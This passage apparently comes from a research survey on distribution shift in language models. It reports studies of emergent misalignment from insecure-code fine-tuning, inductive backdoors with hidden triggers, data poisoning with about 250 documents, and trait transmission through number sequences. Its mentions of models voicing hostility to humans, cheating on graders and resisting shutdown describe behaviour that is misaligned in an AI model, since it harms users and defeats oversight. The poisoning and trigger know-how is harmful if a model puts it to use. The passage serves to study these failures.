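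The smooth curves are averages over a whole year of text. They are useful for estimating how much worse a model's predictions will get if it stays in service for another year, but they are little help in estimating its loss on text that someone picks because the model predicts it badly. Even among Kocur's later terms, the loss varied more than tenfold, and an opponent could search through far more than 14 terms. The curves would also look the same if a model had learned to behave strangely after a marker that appears in none of the test years.

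### Projecting a model forward in time

In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to predict the next version of a model from earlier ones, which might be possible if language changed steadily. They used models of up to 770 million parameters. For the news tasks, they updated a model every month, starting from the previous month's weights, and tested it on the following 12 months. On news summaries, a model trained once in January 2012 had a perplexity about 30% higher on later months than a model updated monthly, or roughly 0.4 extra bits per token.

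They compared three ways of adjusting the weights without any future data. The first averages the weights of past versions. The second multiplies the latest weights by a number below one. The third continues the most recent change:

predicted weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights)

If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.52 in the last month, then setting α to 1 gives a prediction of 0.54.

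None of the methods consistently beat the latest model, and the third consistently did worse. To check whether a poor choice of α was to blame, Madaan and colleagues tuned it on future data, which a real developer wouldn't have. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which moves the weights back towards their earlier values. Shrinking the weights did reduce the loss on the news tasks, but it didn't help on other tasks, including classifying photographs and academic papers. They think shrinking makes the model less overconfident, because the weights grow as monthly training continues. If so, the gain came from more cautious predictions rather than from anticipating how the language would change.

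Other studies report more success using extra information or a different approach. Nylund and colleagues reported successful extrapolation, but Madaan and colleagues note that this earlier study used unlabelled text from the target period and tuned its settings on future data. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* reports that models built on a dated history of documents can predict later documents better than models that ignore dates. Some trends in text may therefore be predictable even though extrapolating weights failed. That failure fits the theoretical results, because past data don't determine what comes next without assumptions about how the source changes.

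### Models with several cutoffs

Many models' training data has no single end date, though these experiments mostly assume one. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, and selected 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the average score, using a statistical method that doesn't require the number of changes to be set in advance.

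| Model | Stated cutoff | Detected changes | Average score in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the separate drops may correspond to different stages of training, but they could have other causes. People go on writing about an event for years, so any collection of text will contain relatively little about its last months. The models in the table are also tuned assistants that can refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 29% of the questions in the first period, 47% in the second and 95% in the third, so some of the drop may reflect caution.

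Base models don't have this second problem, because researchers can measure their loss directly. One method estimates the end of a model's training data from the date of the text that the model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compared these estimates with the known end dates for 13 models and found an average error of 2.7 years. For RedPajama-7B, whose data ran to June 2023, the estimate was June 2019. An estimate based on the verb tense that a model associates with each year was off by less than a year.

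Old material in recent web crawls may explain the large errors. Pęzik and colleagues cite earlier work which found that these crawls contain a lot of it, including repeated copies of outdated pages. A model trained on some text from 2023 can therefore still predict the 2019 version of a page best. Text from a year or two before the stated cutoff may already be rare enough in training to count as off-distribution.

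## Experiments: models trained on unusual continuations

Period models such as talkie predict badly on text that their training data didn't cover. Fine-tuning on unusual continuations can instead make a model fail on ordinary questions. To study this, researchers fine-tune a model on a small, unusual dataset and then ask it questions about unrelated topics. A low log loss on the fine-tuning set doesn't show how well the model will answer, because nothing in the set resembles the questions.

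### Old names for birds

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 short exchanges. In each one, a user asks for a species of bird, and the reply is a name used in the 19th century but not today. After three passes through this set, the model behaved as if it were the 19th century, even on questions unrelated to birds. It answered that the United States has 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

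The researchers call this weird generalization, and they produced it with several other datasets. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. A model trained to name only Israeli foods gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another dataset contained 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and also true of many other people, but a model trained on them all adopted a Hitler persona.

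Betley and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on open models, so the effect isn't limited to GPT-4.1. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) reproduced the result for German cities on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The model's outputs mentioned German nationalism unprompted, though its fine-tuning data contained no nationalist text.

Probability explains part of this. Suppose a modern speaker would give an archaic bird name one time in a hundred, and a 19th-century speaker would always give one. The chance that the modern speaker gives 208 archaic names in a row is 10⁻⁴¹⁶. To lower its loss, the model has to stop predicting like a modern speaker, at least when someone asks for a bird. But a model that stays modern on every other subject fits the 208 examples equally well, and this exception should be easy to learn because every prompt asks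 for the same thing.

So the training data didn't determine which of the two solutions the model learned. Betley and colleagues suggest that pretraining did. GPT-4.1's pretraining data presumably included many 19th-century speakers and none who spoke that way only when naming birds, so the general solution was closer to what the network could already represent. They also cite an experiment on harmful medical advice, in which a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger weights than one that misbehaved broadly to fit the data equally well.

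Simplicity favours the model without an exception. In the rare-marker example, that was the model the developer wanted, but here it is the unwanted one. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, and they have no general method for predicting what a new dataset will do.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

The most thorough measurements of this effect concern computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with a reply that consisted only of code with a security flaw. On new requests of the same kind, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

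The researchers then asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers left out incoherent ones. About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. In some it said that AIs should enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. With GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment, and the later work on bird names treats it as one case of weird generalization.

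Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code, in otherwise similar training, did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. In the third comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. These models did not become similarly misaligned either, although they were trained on the same replies.

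The third result makes sense for a next-token predictor. A security flaw is an ordinary continuation when the user has asked for one. After a plain request for help, the same flaw is evidence that the writer may be careless or malicious, and such a person would also write differently about other things. Betley and colleagues similarly suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters more than the content of its messages.

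Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. The researchers had a model continue nearly 15,000 number sequences under an instruction to be evil, then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The new model gave misaligned answers, while models trained on numbers from a neutral or helpful assistant gave almost none. Many of the numbers had unpleasant associations, such as 666, which might have explained the result. But *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* later reported that training on numbers generated by a misaligned model can cause misalignment even after removing every reply that contains any of 34 such numbers. A person reading the remaining sequences would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

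Stopping the training early doesn't look like a remedy either. Betley and colleagues tested copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model saved at successive points in training (checkpoints). The models trained on insecure code began to differ in misalignment from those trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while they were still getting better at the coding task. Stopping early enough to avoid the misalignment would therefore have left the task only partly learned.

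### Does it happen in base models?

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had already been trained as assistants, so the effect might have depended on that training. To check, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned five copies of the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code. These models replied to every question with more code, so the researchers embedded the eight questions in the source code of a small web application. In that setting, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while base models trained on secure code did not. The rate was also higher than for the assistant version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the same setting.

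The comparison between the two rates is shaky because an answer can be misaligned and also be the kind of insecure code the model had learned to write. One model, for example, wrote code for a pop-up message inviting the visitor to join a cult. The researchers applied a stricter filter and checked by hand that most of the remaining answers contained something worse than bad code. The experiment is good evidence that the effect doesn't require training as an assistant, but it gives little indication of how strong the effect is without that training.

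The result also depends on when pretraining stops. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took many checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo3, a family of open models, and fine-tuned them on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect flipped repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

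Their other tests, which used prompts without fine-tuning, suggest why. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model around a hundred innocuous facts about Hitler, as questions and answers, and then asked who was speaking. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, it named Hitler about 90% of the time. But its accuracy on follow-up questions that required connecting the facts, such as the name of the speaker's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The model's pretraining loss and scores on common benchmarks stayed steady throughout. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the internal representations behind this kind of generalization break and recover as pretraining goes on.

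Model size also seems to affect emergent misalignment, though findings differ on how much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion. Betley and colleagues cite another group that used bad medical, financial and sporting advice to induce it in models as small as half a billion parameters, with rates of up to 40%. A size threshold found with one set of data and questions probably won't hold for another.

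### A cue that the training data never contained

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only after a particular cue, called the trigger. In the usual experiment, the fine-tuning data contain both the trigger and the behaviour. For example, a model might learn from examples to write normally when the prompt gives one year and to misbehave when it gives another. The rare marker from the theoretical examples is this kind of trigger if the training set includes it.

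In an inductive backdoor, neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the fine-tuning data. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match the character Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and later films. In the first *Terminator* film, set in 1984, he plays a machine sent to kill. When the researchers told the fine-tuned model that the year was 1984, it adopted malevolent goals, the opposite of those in its fine-tuning data. The model had apparently learned from fine-tuning which character it was playing, and from pretraining how that character behaves in the first film.

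This failure would be hard to find by reading the data. A reviewer would see only good intentions and would find no suspicious cue in the fine-tuning set. To predict the failure, the reviewer would have to recognise the films and think to ask about that year.

A second experiment shows that training loss does not always reveal when a backdoor forms. The researchers trained the model on random-looking strings, each containing a number, and paired each string with the behaviour of the American president with that number. They left some presidents out. The model learned to act as the missing presidents only with some random seeds. In those runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in the training loss. Two runs with similar loss curves could therefore respond very differently to a string that neither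 had seen.

### Statements that change predictions

The idea that a model can combine separate pieces of its training text is older than these experiments. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) asked what a model would predict when two kinds of training text support different predictions. In their example, a model asked for London weather reports from 2050 could copy the temperatures in past reports, or it could raise them because its training text also includes papers about climate change.

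The researchers tested this with invented profiles of teachers. In 300 examples, about 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse in some runs. The fine-tuning data also included general statements about countries that had no profiles, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. The researchers measured how much these statements changed the model's predictions of an Italian teacher's sex, compared with a model trained only on the profiles.

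They measured the shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. The statements shifted the log-odds in the expected direction for every model. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the average shift was 0.52 nats, enough to raise a probability of 20% to about 30%. For Llama-2 7B it was 1.46 nats, enough to raise 20% to about 52%. A model whose predictions fully reflected the statements would have given about 90%. Much smaller versions of GPT-3 also showed an effect, which grew surprisingly little with model size.

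To test whether a model had only learned that "Italy" and "women" occur close together, Meinke and Evans asked about teachers from a country's capital, which the statements hadn't mentioned. They also tried statements that named only a country's large cities, and statements that avoided the exact words "male" and "female". The shifts became smaller but stayed positive in every case, which is hard to explain by word matching.

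At the time, they saw no cause for concern in effects this weak. The later effects are much stronger, but the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. In the 2023 experiments, the statements competed with examples that supported the opposite answer, while nothing in the later set of bird names contradicted the idea that the year was 1880.

### Training that selects among existing behaviours

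In the experiments described so far, fine-tuning gave a model a new behaviour. It can also bring out one of several behaviours that the model already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which they could observe this. A policy here is a rule for responding to prompts, and a conditional policy responds differently to different kinds of prompt.

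The researchers put a label, A or B, in front of each of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. They then wrote transcripts for two imaginary characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite, and both begin by giving their name. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 1,500 transcripts, half from each character. The model then replied as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label.

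The next stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Correct answers earned a reward, and every question carried label A. The model soon replied as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same apart from the label, so the model hadn't lost the knowledge it needed. Training on label B instead produced the same pattern with the labels swapped.

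The mathematics of an idealised version is short. Give each policy i a score ηᵢ, and let its share of the mixture be wᵢ, which is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all the exponentials. If rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training questions, then training moves the scores at the rate

change in ηᵢ = wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture)

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of one half, and on questions labelled A, Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Alice has nearly the whole mixture. The formula doesn't include rewards on questions outside the training set.

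When several policies earn the same top reward, training favors the one that starts with the largest share, and can turn a slight initial lead into near certainty. If the tied policies differ only on kinds of prompt not used in training, their initial shares determine how the model will behave on those prompts.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built a version with years in place of letters, which is relevant to keeping a model current by retraining it on recent tasks. It contained three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. The mixture was heavily weighted towards the 2024 policy. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 and then from 2026.

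| After | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| Training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| Training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each update corrected the model's behavior for the year it covered, but not for the next year. Only 5% of the initial transcripts followed the policy that answers up to 2026, but that policy was still available when the second update rewarded it. The first update had evidently changed which policy the model expressed without erasing the others.

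The researchers put these policies into the model themselves, so the results don't show that ordinary pretraining creates anything similar. The pattern also appeared in three other models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the artificial labels with two different collections of questions. They describe the models as existence proofs that a model can succeed in training and still fail elsewhere in a structured way.

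### Training on what a model already does

Training a model on behaviour it already shows can change what it does elsewhere, even when the training looks ordinary. Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, mainly with a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters. In one setting, each prompt tells the model to follow a language tag and then asks an everyday question, such as how to make a cake. The model answers in the language the tag names, either English or Spanish.

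The researchers then trained the model only on prompts with the English tag, using English replies from another model. Following the tag and always writing English would each fit this data perfectly. The model had followed the tag before this training, and so had the model that supplied the replies. After the training, it answered in English even when the prompt had the Spanish tag.

Small changes to the tags reversed the result.

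| Tags in training | Tag in the test | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| English | Spanish | Answers in English |
| Spanish | English | Still follows the tag |
| English, French or German | Spanish | Still follows the tag |
| English, British English or Scottish English | Spanish | Answers in some form of English |

The third row is fairly easy to explain, because the model has to read the tag to choose between three languages. In the fourth row, ignoring the tag makes predictions only slightly worse, because the three kinds of English are so similar. The difference between the first two rows is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data contain more English than Spanish, but they find this explanation unsatisfying. In another setting, a model trained to mention plants on request also mentioned plants when told to mention animals, yet the same procedure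 failed with elephants and cats.

One possible explanation is a penalty on large weights, which shrinks weights that don't help a network fit its training data. In a toy predictor with the formula a + b × tag, where the tag is always 0 in training, b never affects the loss, so the penalty shrinks it to zero and the predictor stops responding to the tag. But this doesn't explain why a large model loses the ability to follow the tag before it loses its many other unused abilities. Most of the models that changed could still reason well and follow other instructions. Xu and colleagues doubt that any short theory would predict all their results.

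Training a model on another model's replies changed its behaviour more often than training it on its own replies or with reinforcement learning. Diluting the training data with 90% unrelated instruction-following examples made little difference. Larger models were more likely to change, which surprised the researchers.

### Poisoned training data

If narrow data can change a model by accident, someone could also plant such data on purpose, which is called data poisoning. How practical this is depends mainly on how much of the training text an attacker would have to control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 altered documents were enough to compromise all of them to a similar degree, although the largest models were trained on over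 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number needed was also nearly constant when the altered documents were in the fine-tuning data.

If each altered document had 1,000 tokens, the altered documents together would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset. A test set of 10,000 documents from the same source would have roughly a 1% chance of containing one. Testers who compared average losses would therefore be very unlikely to notice, for the same reason as with the rare marker.

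In other experiments, an effect without a trigger required far more data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the fine-tuning examples had to contain insecure code before the model became broadly misaligned. When Betley, Cocola and colleagues gave the facts about Hitler a distinctive format and mixed them with ordinary helpful exchanges, 3% was enough. The model took on the persona only when a prompt used that format, so it would have passed a test made of normal prompts. The difference probably arises because clean examples contradict a behaviour that appears everywhere, but not one that depends on a cue they never contain.

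These are demonstrations under favourable conditions. Betley, Cocola and colleagues didn't try to get their data into a real training set or test whether a filter would catch it.

### How much does the format explain?

Many of these datasets repeat a single format. Every bird prompt asks the same thing, and every reply in the insecure-code dataset is a block of code. A sceptic could argue that models learn to associate a behaviour with a format, and that researchers find the behaviour because their test prompts resemble the training data.

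Format has a large influence. GPT-4o trained on the evil numbers was most misaligned when questions had the same structure as the training prompts. Every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected, became more misaligned when asked to answer in Python code. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, behaviour changed much more often when the training and test prompts differed only in a tag or number than when they gave different instructions.

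But format can't be the whole cause. The secure code and the numbers from a helpful assistant had the same formats as the data that caused misalignment, but training on them did not have that effect. In the bird-name experiment, a rigid format should have confined the behaviour to questions about birds, yet it also appeared in answers to other questions.

The objection is stronger against a proposed remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when the model is in use. The model then learns less of the behaviour, much as in the experiment where users asked for insecure code. A sceptic might reply that any fixed phrase would work, because the model would associate the behaviour with the phrase and stop when the phrase was gone.

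Xu and colleagues tested this on a model trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are graded. The real instruction greatly reduced the cheating, but a string of gibberish in its place did not, so a fixed phrase wasn't sufficient. The wording also mattered. When they expressed the instruction as a flag set to 0 or 1, it worked no better than no instruction, and perhaps worse. Rephrasing the test prompt made the instruction effective again.

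A misbehavior rate such as 20% therefore applies only to the questions and format used to measure it. A model that showed no misbehavior on plain questions may still misbehave when a user asks for code.

### Possible, but how common?

A single constructed case can prove that a failure is possible. The experiment with 208 bird names is enough to refute the claim that narrow training has only narrow effects, but it can't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers chose the data with an effect in mind.

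In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search instead of hand-picking examples. They wanted sets of about 150 ordinary-looking exchanges that would give a small Qwen model one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as acting distressed or writing as if in the 19th century. The search produced 9,119 candidate sets, of which 6,575 still raised the rate of the behaviour according to a stronger judge. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models on these sets, 72% of the sets had a significant effect on all five.

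They also asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and guess which of the eight behaviours each one induced. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets induced several of the behaviours. A recent OpenAI model was right 86% of the time, partly because it often chose resistance to being shut down, which two-thirds of the sets in the study induced.

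Datasets with hidden side effects are therefore plentiful and hard for people to recognise. The search found 6,575 of them and would have found more with more computing power, but the share of unselected datasets with such effects could still be tiny. Many of the effects were modest, some disappeared when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning, and the effects of the most surprising datasets carried over to other models less often.

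Models also learn patterns that their developers did not intend. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found such patterns in a range of leading and open models and traced them to the models' training data. In one experiment, examples of correcting false claims taught a model to reject true ones too, and adding examples of accepting true claims reduced the problem. Ye and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made its model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

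Full-scale training may also produce weaker effects than these experiments did. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that a small, uniform dataset doesn't realistically represent real training, which mixes many kinds of text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test closer to a developer's usual process. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on fictional stories of AIs choosing harmful actions. The stories made the model less aligned in situations like those they depicted, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

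## Experiments: whether a model's own probabilities give warning

Researchers could recognise the failures of period models, and of models trained on unusual continuations, because they already had the right answers. Users mostly don't have those answers, but they may have the probabilities the model assigns to the text it reads and writes. If those probabilities changed noticeably whenever the data changed, a shift would be much less dangerous.

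### Low likelihood as an alarm

A next-token predictor assigns a probability to any text, so an obvious way to detect a shift is to compute the log loss of each input and set aside those with unusually high loss. Researchers had proposed versions of this since the 1990s, usually with one model to make predictions and a second to check whether each input resembled the training data.

A model's own probabilities failed badly as a warning in a test on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on one collection of small pictures and measured its loss on another in bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel.

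| Training images | Test images | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Animals and vehicles (held out) | 3.46 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing | Clothing (held out) | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

Summed over the 3,072 dimensions of each colour picture, the loss was about 3,300 bits lower for the average house number than for the average familiar picture. An alarm for high loss would have missed nearly all the house numbers. Two other kinds of model had the same problem, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts text. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give a lower loss to animals and vehicles than to house numbers.

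The cause isn't specific to images. A model that perfectly matches the earlier source, which emits "yes" three-quarters of the time, has a loss of about 811 bits on a typical text of 1,000 tokens but only 415 bits on a text of 1,000 yeses. The all-yes text is the most probable text of that length, yet the source would produce it only about once in 10¹²⁵ attempts. Each text with exactly 250 noes is far less probable, but there are about 2⁸⁰⁶ of them, so the source almost always emits a text with roughly 250 noes. Information theorists call such texts the typical set, meaning the texts whose loss is close to the entropy of the source.

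Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers were an example of this. The clothing model assigned an all-black image the highest probability density of any input they tried, but it never generated one.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) gave a related explanation in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. They split log loss into entropy and KL divergence, both of which change with the data. A source that emits only "yes" has zero entropy and a divergence of 0.415 bits per token, so its loss is 0.415. The familiar source has an entropy of 0.81 and zero divergence, so its loss is 0.81. Simple data can therefore have a low loss even under a perfect model of the training data. They add that poor fit probably contributes too, because a perfect model would give an infinite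 loss to any image that its training source could never produce.

The clearest evidence that simplicity matters comes from *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019). They started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The model's loss on the images fell at every step, although its training data contained nothing like them.

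### Two repairs

To remedy this, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) treated a loss that is too low as just as suspicious as one that is too high. Their typicality test averages the loss over a batch of new inputs and flags the batch if that average is too far from the training average in either direction. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out familiar data. The test would catch the 1,000 yeses but miss a text that repeats "yes yes yes no" in strict order, because its average loss is exactly 0.81 bits, the same as for familiar text. On images, the test caught several of the difficult cases, but its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically with the type of model.

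Serrà and colleagues instead subtracted the size of the compressed file:

alarm score = log loss − compressed size in bits

A general-purpose compressor can store a thousand yeses, or a repeating pattern, in very few bits, so both would get a high score. It can't store an ordinary text from the source in much less than 811 bits, so ordinary texts score around zero or below. Since any compressor corresponds to a way of assigning probabilities, the score is a likelihood ratio between two models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy of the new data appears in both terms and cancels on average, so the average score measures how much worse the trained model fits the new data than the compressor does.

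Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For Glow and the house numbers, subtracting the compressed size raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was much smaller for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to the training set. There, the AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.74 with Glow and barely changed with a version of PixelCNN. The ratio also depends on the reference model, because if that model fits the new data as badly as the trained model does, their errors cancel along with the entropy.

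### What happens with text

A language model's loss gives some indication of how unfamiliar a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found a strong correlation between the perplexity of statements under OLMo, whose training data are public, and how often their word sequences appear in that data. But loss is a much better warning for some kinds of text than for others. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested loss as a warning signal on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on a large mixed collection called the Pile, alongside a purpose-built detector.

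| Unfamiliar text | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of the purpose-built detector |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Covid | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Clinical | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 4Chan | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Reports | 0.48 | 0.68 |

Perplexity was no better than guessing on the reports, probably because the perplexity of ordinary text already varies so much. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a study of recognising machine-written text, found that the average log loss per token of human writing was about 2.08 on general web text and 2.44 on academic text. The losses were also nearly twice as spread out for passages of 64 tokens as for passages of 512. A threshold that suits long web pages will therefore raise false alarms on short or academic text.

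Work in the same field supports using the ratio. Detectors of machine-written text treat a low loss as suspicious, and *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) shows that this wrongly flags formal human prose because it is predictable. Comparing the loss with a reference removed the bias. For a fine-tuned model, Zhang (2024) found a convenient reference in the pretrained model it started from, as described in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. If fine-tuning on legal contracts made a text less probable, or hardly more so, the text probably isn't a contract. Zhang reports that this works for spam and for questions outside a system's specialty, with no further training.

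Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would miss failures on text that looks normal. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) describes tuned models whose answers become much less thorough when a user forbids commas or the word "the". Full answers that obey the rule aren't improbable. Under the base models of two of the three families tested, their perplexity was only 1.15 and 1.51 times that of unrestricted answers, though the comparison used only 20 pairs per model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong at a very low perplexity, so low perplexity can't rule out every failure. Roughly, changing one token in a long context barely changes the predictions, even where it changes the right answer.

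### Answer sets with a promised success rate

Alarms test the input, but one can also test whether a given level of confidence in the model's answers still corresponds to the same accuracy after the data change. Conformal prediction is a popular way to use this confidence because its guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are.

Suppose a developer has 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and wants a system that returns a set of answers containing the correct one at least 90% of the time. For each question, the developer computes a score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and uses the 90th smallest score as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the system returns every answer to a new question that has a probability of at least 0.2. The 90% rate is guaranteed if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning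 that all 100 could equally well have come in any order. A poor model can also meet the guarantee, but it does so by returning large sets.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, broke exchangeability without changing the data. They instead changed quantization and temperature, two settings that operators often adjust after calibration. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature is the number that divides the model's scores before they are turned into probabilities, and lowering it shifts probability toward the highest-scoring options. They calibrated eight small models under each of 12 combinations of settings, then ran them all with strong quantization and a temperature of 0.5.

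| Benchmark | Same settings | Average over other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

Each figure is the share of questions whose answer set contained the correct answer, averaged over the models. On a fourth benchmark, the average stayed within a few percentage points of the target.

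For example, suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prediction set includes every answer above 0.2, so it contains the first two. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to about 0.78, 0.196 and 0.02, which removes the second answer from the set. The ranking is unchanged, but the set now misses the correct answer whenever it is the second one.

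The size of the drop in coverage was hard to predict. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over the temperatures in use instead of fixing a low one, coverage on MMLU-Pro recovered to 0.842 on average, while coverage for one model on DBpedia-14 fell to 0.220 in its worst pairing. Other mismatches made the sets too large. Using the largest threshold from all 12 combinations restored the target coverage almost everywhere, but it made the sets larger and only works for settings that the developer thought to include.

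The data never changed in the audit, so it isn't direct evidence about new kinds of text. It does show that the guarantee is fragile, because anything that changes the scores can break it, including a change of data. As in the earlier example of common and rare cases, answer sets can meet a 90% target on familiar data while missing the truth in every rare case. Their coverage then falls as such cases become common.

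### Methods that keep part of their calibration

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) measures calibration with and without a change in the data. Its method, BASC, relies on self-consistency, which is how often a model gives the same answer when it tries a question again. Measuring self-consistency well takes many attempts per question. BASC instead has the model answer each of a few hundred practice questions twice and records whether the two answers agree. Each result is noisy, but together they are enough to fit a correction that turns a score from a single answer into a confidence. The score can be the model's ordinary token probability or the output of a predictor of agreement trained on the model's internal state.

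The table shows the calibration error when the practice questions came from the same dataset as the test and when they came from a different one.

| Confidence from | Maths, same | Maths, different | General questions, same | General questions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
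| BASC with a trained predictor | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| 100 attempts at each test question | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

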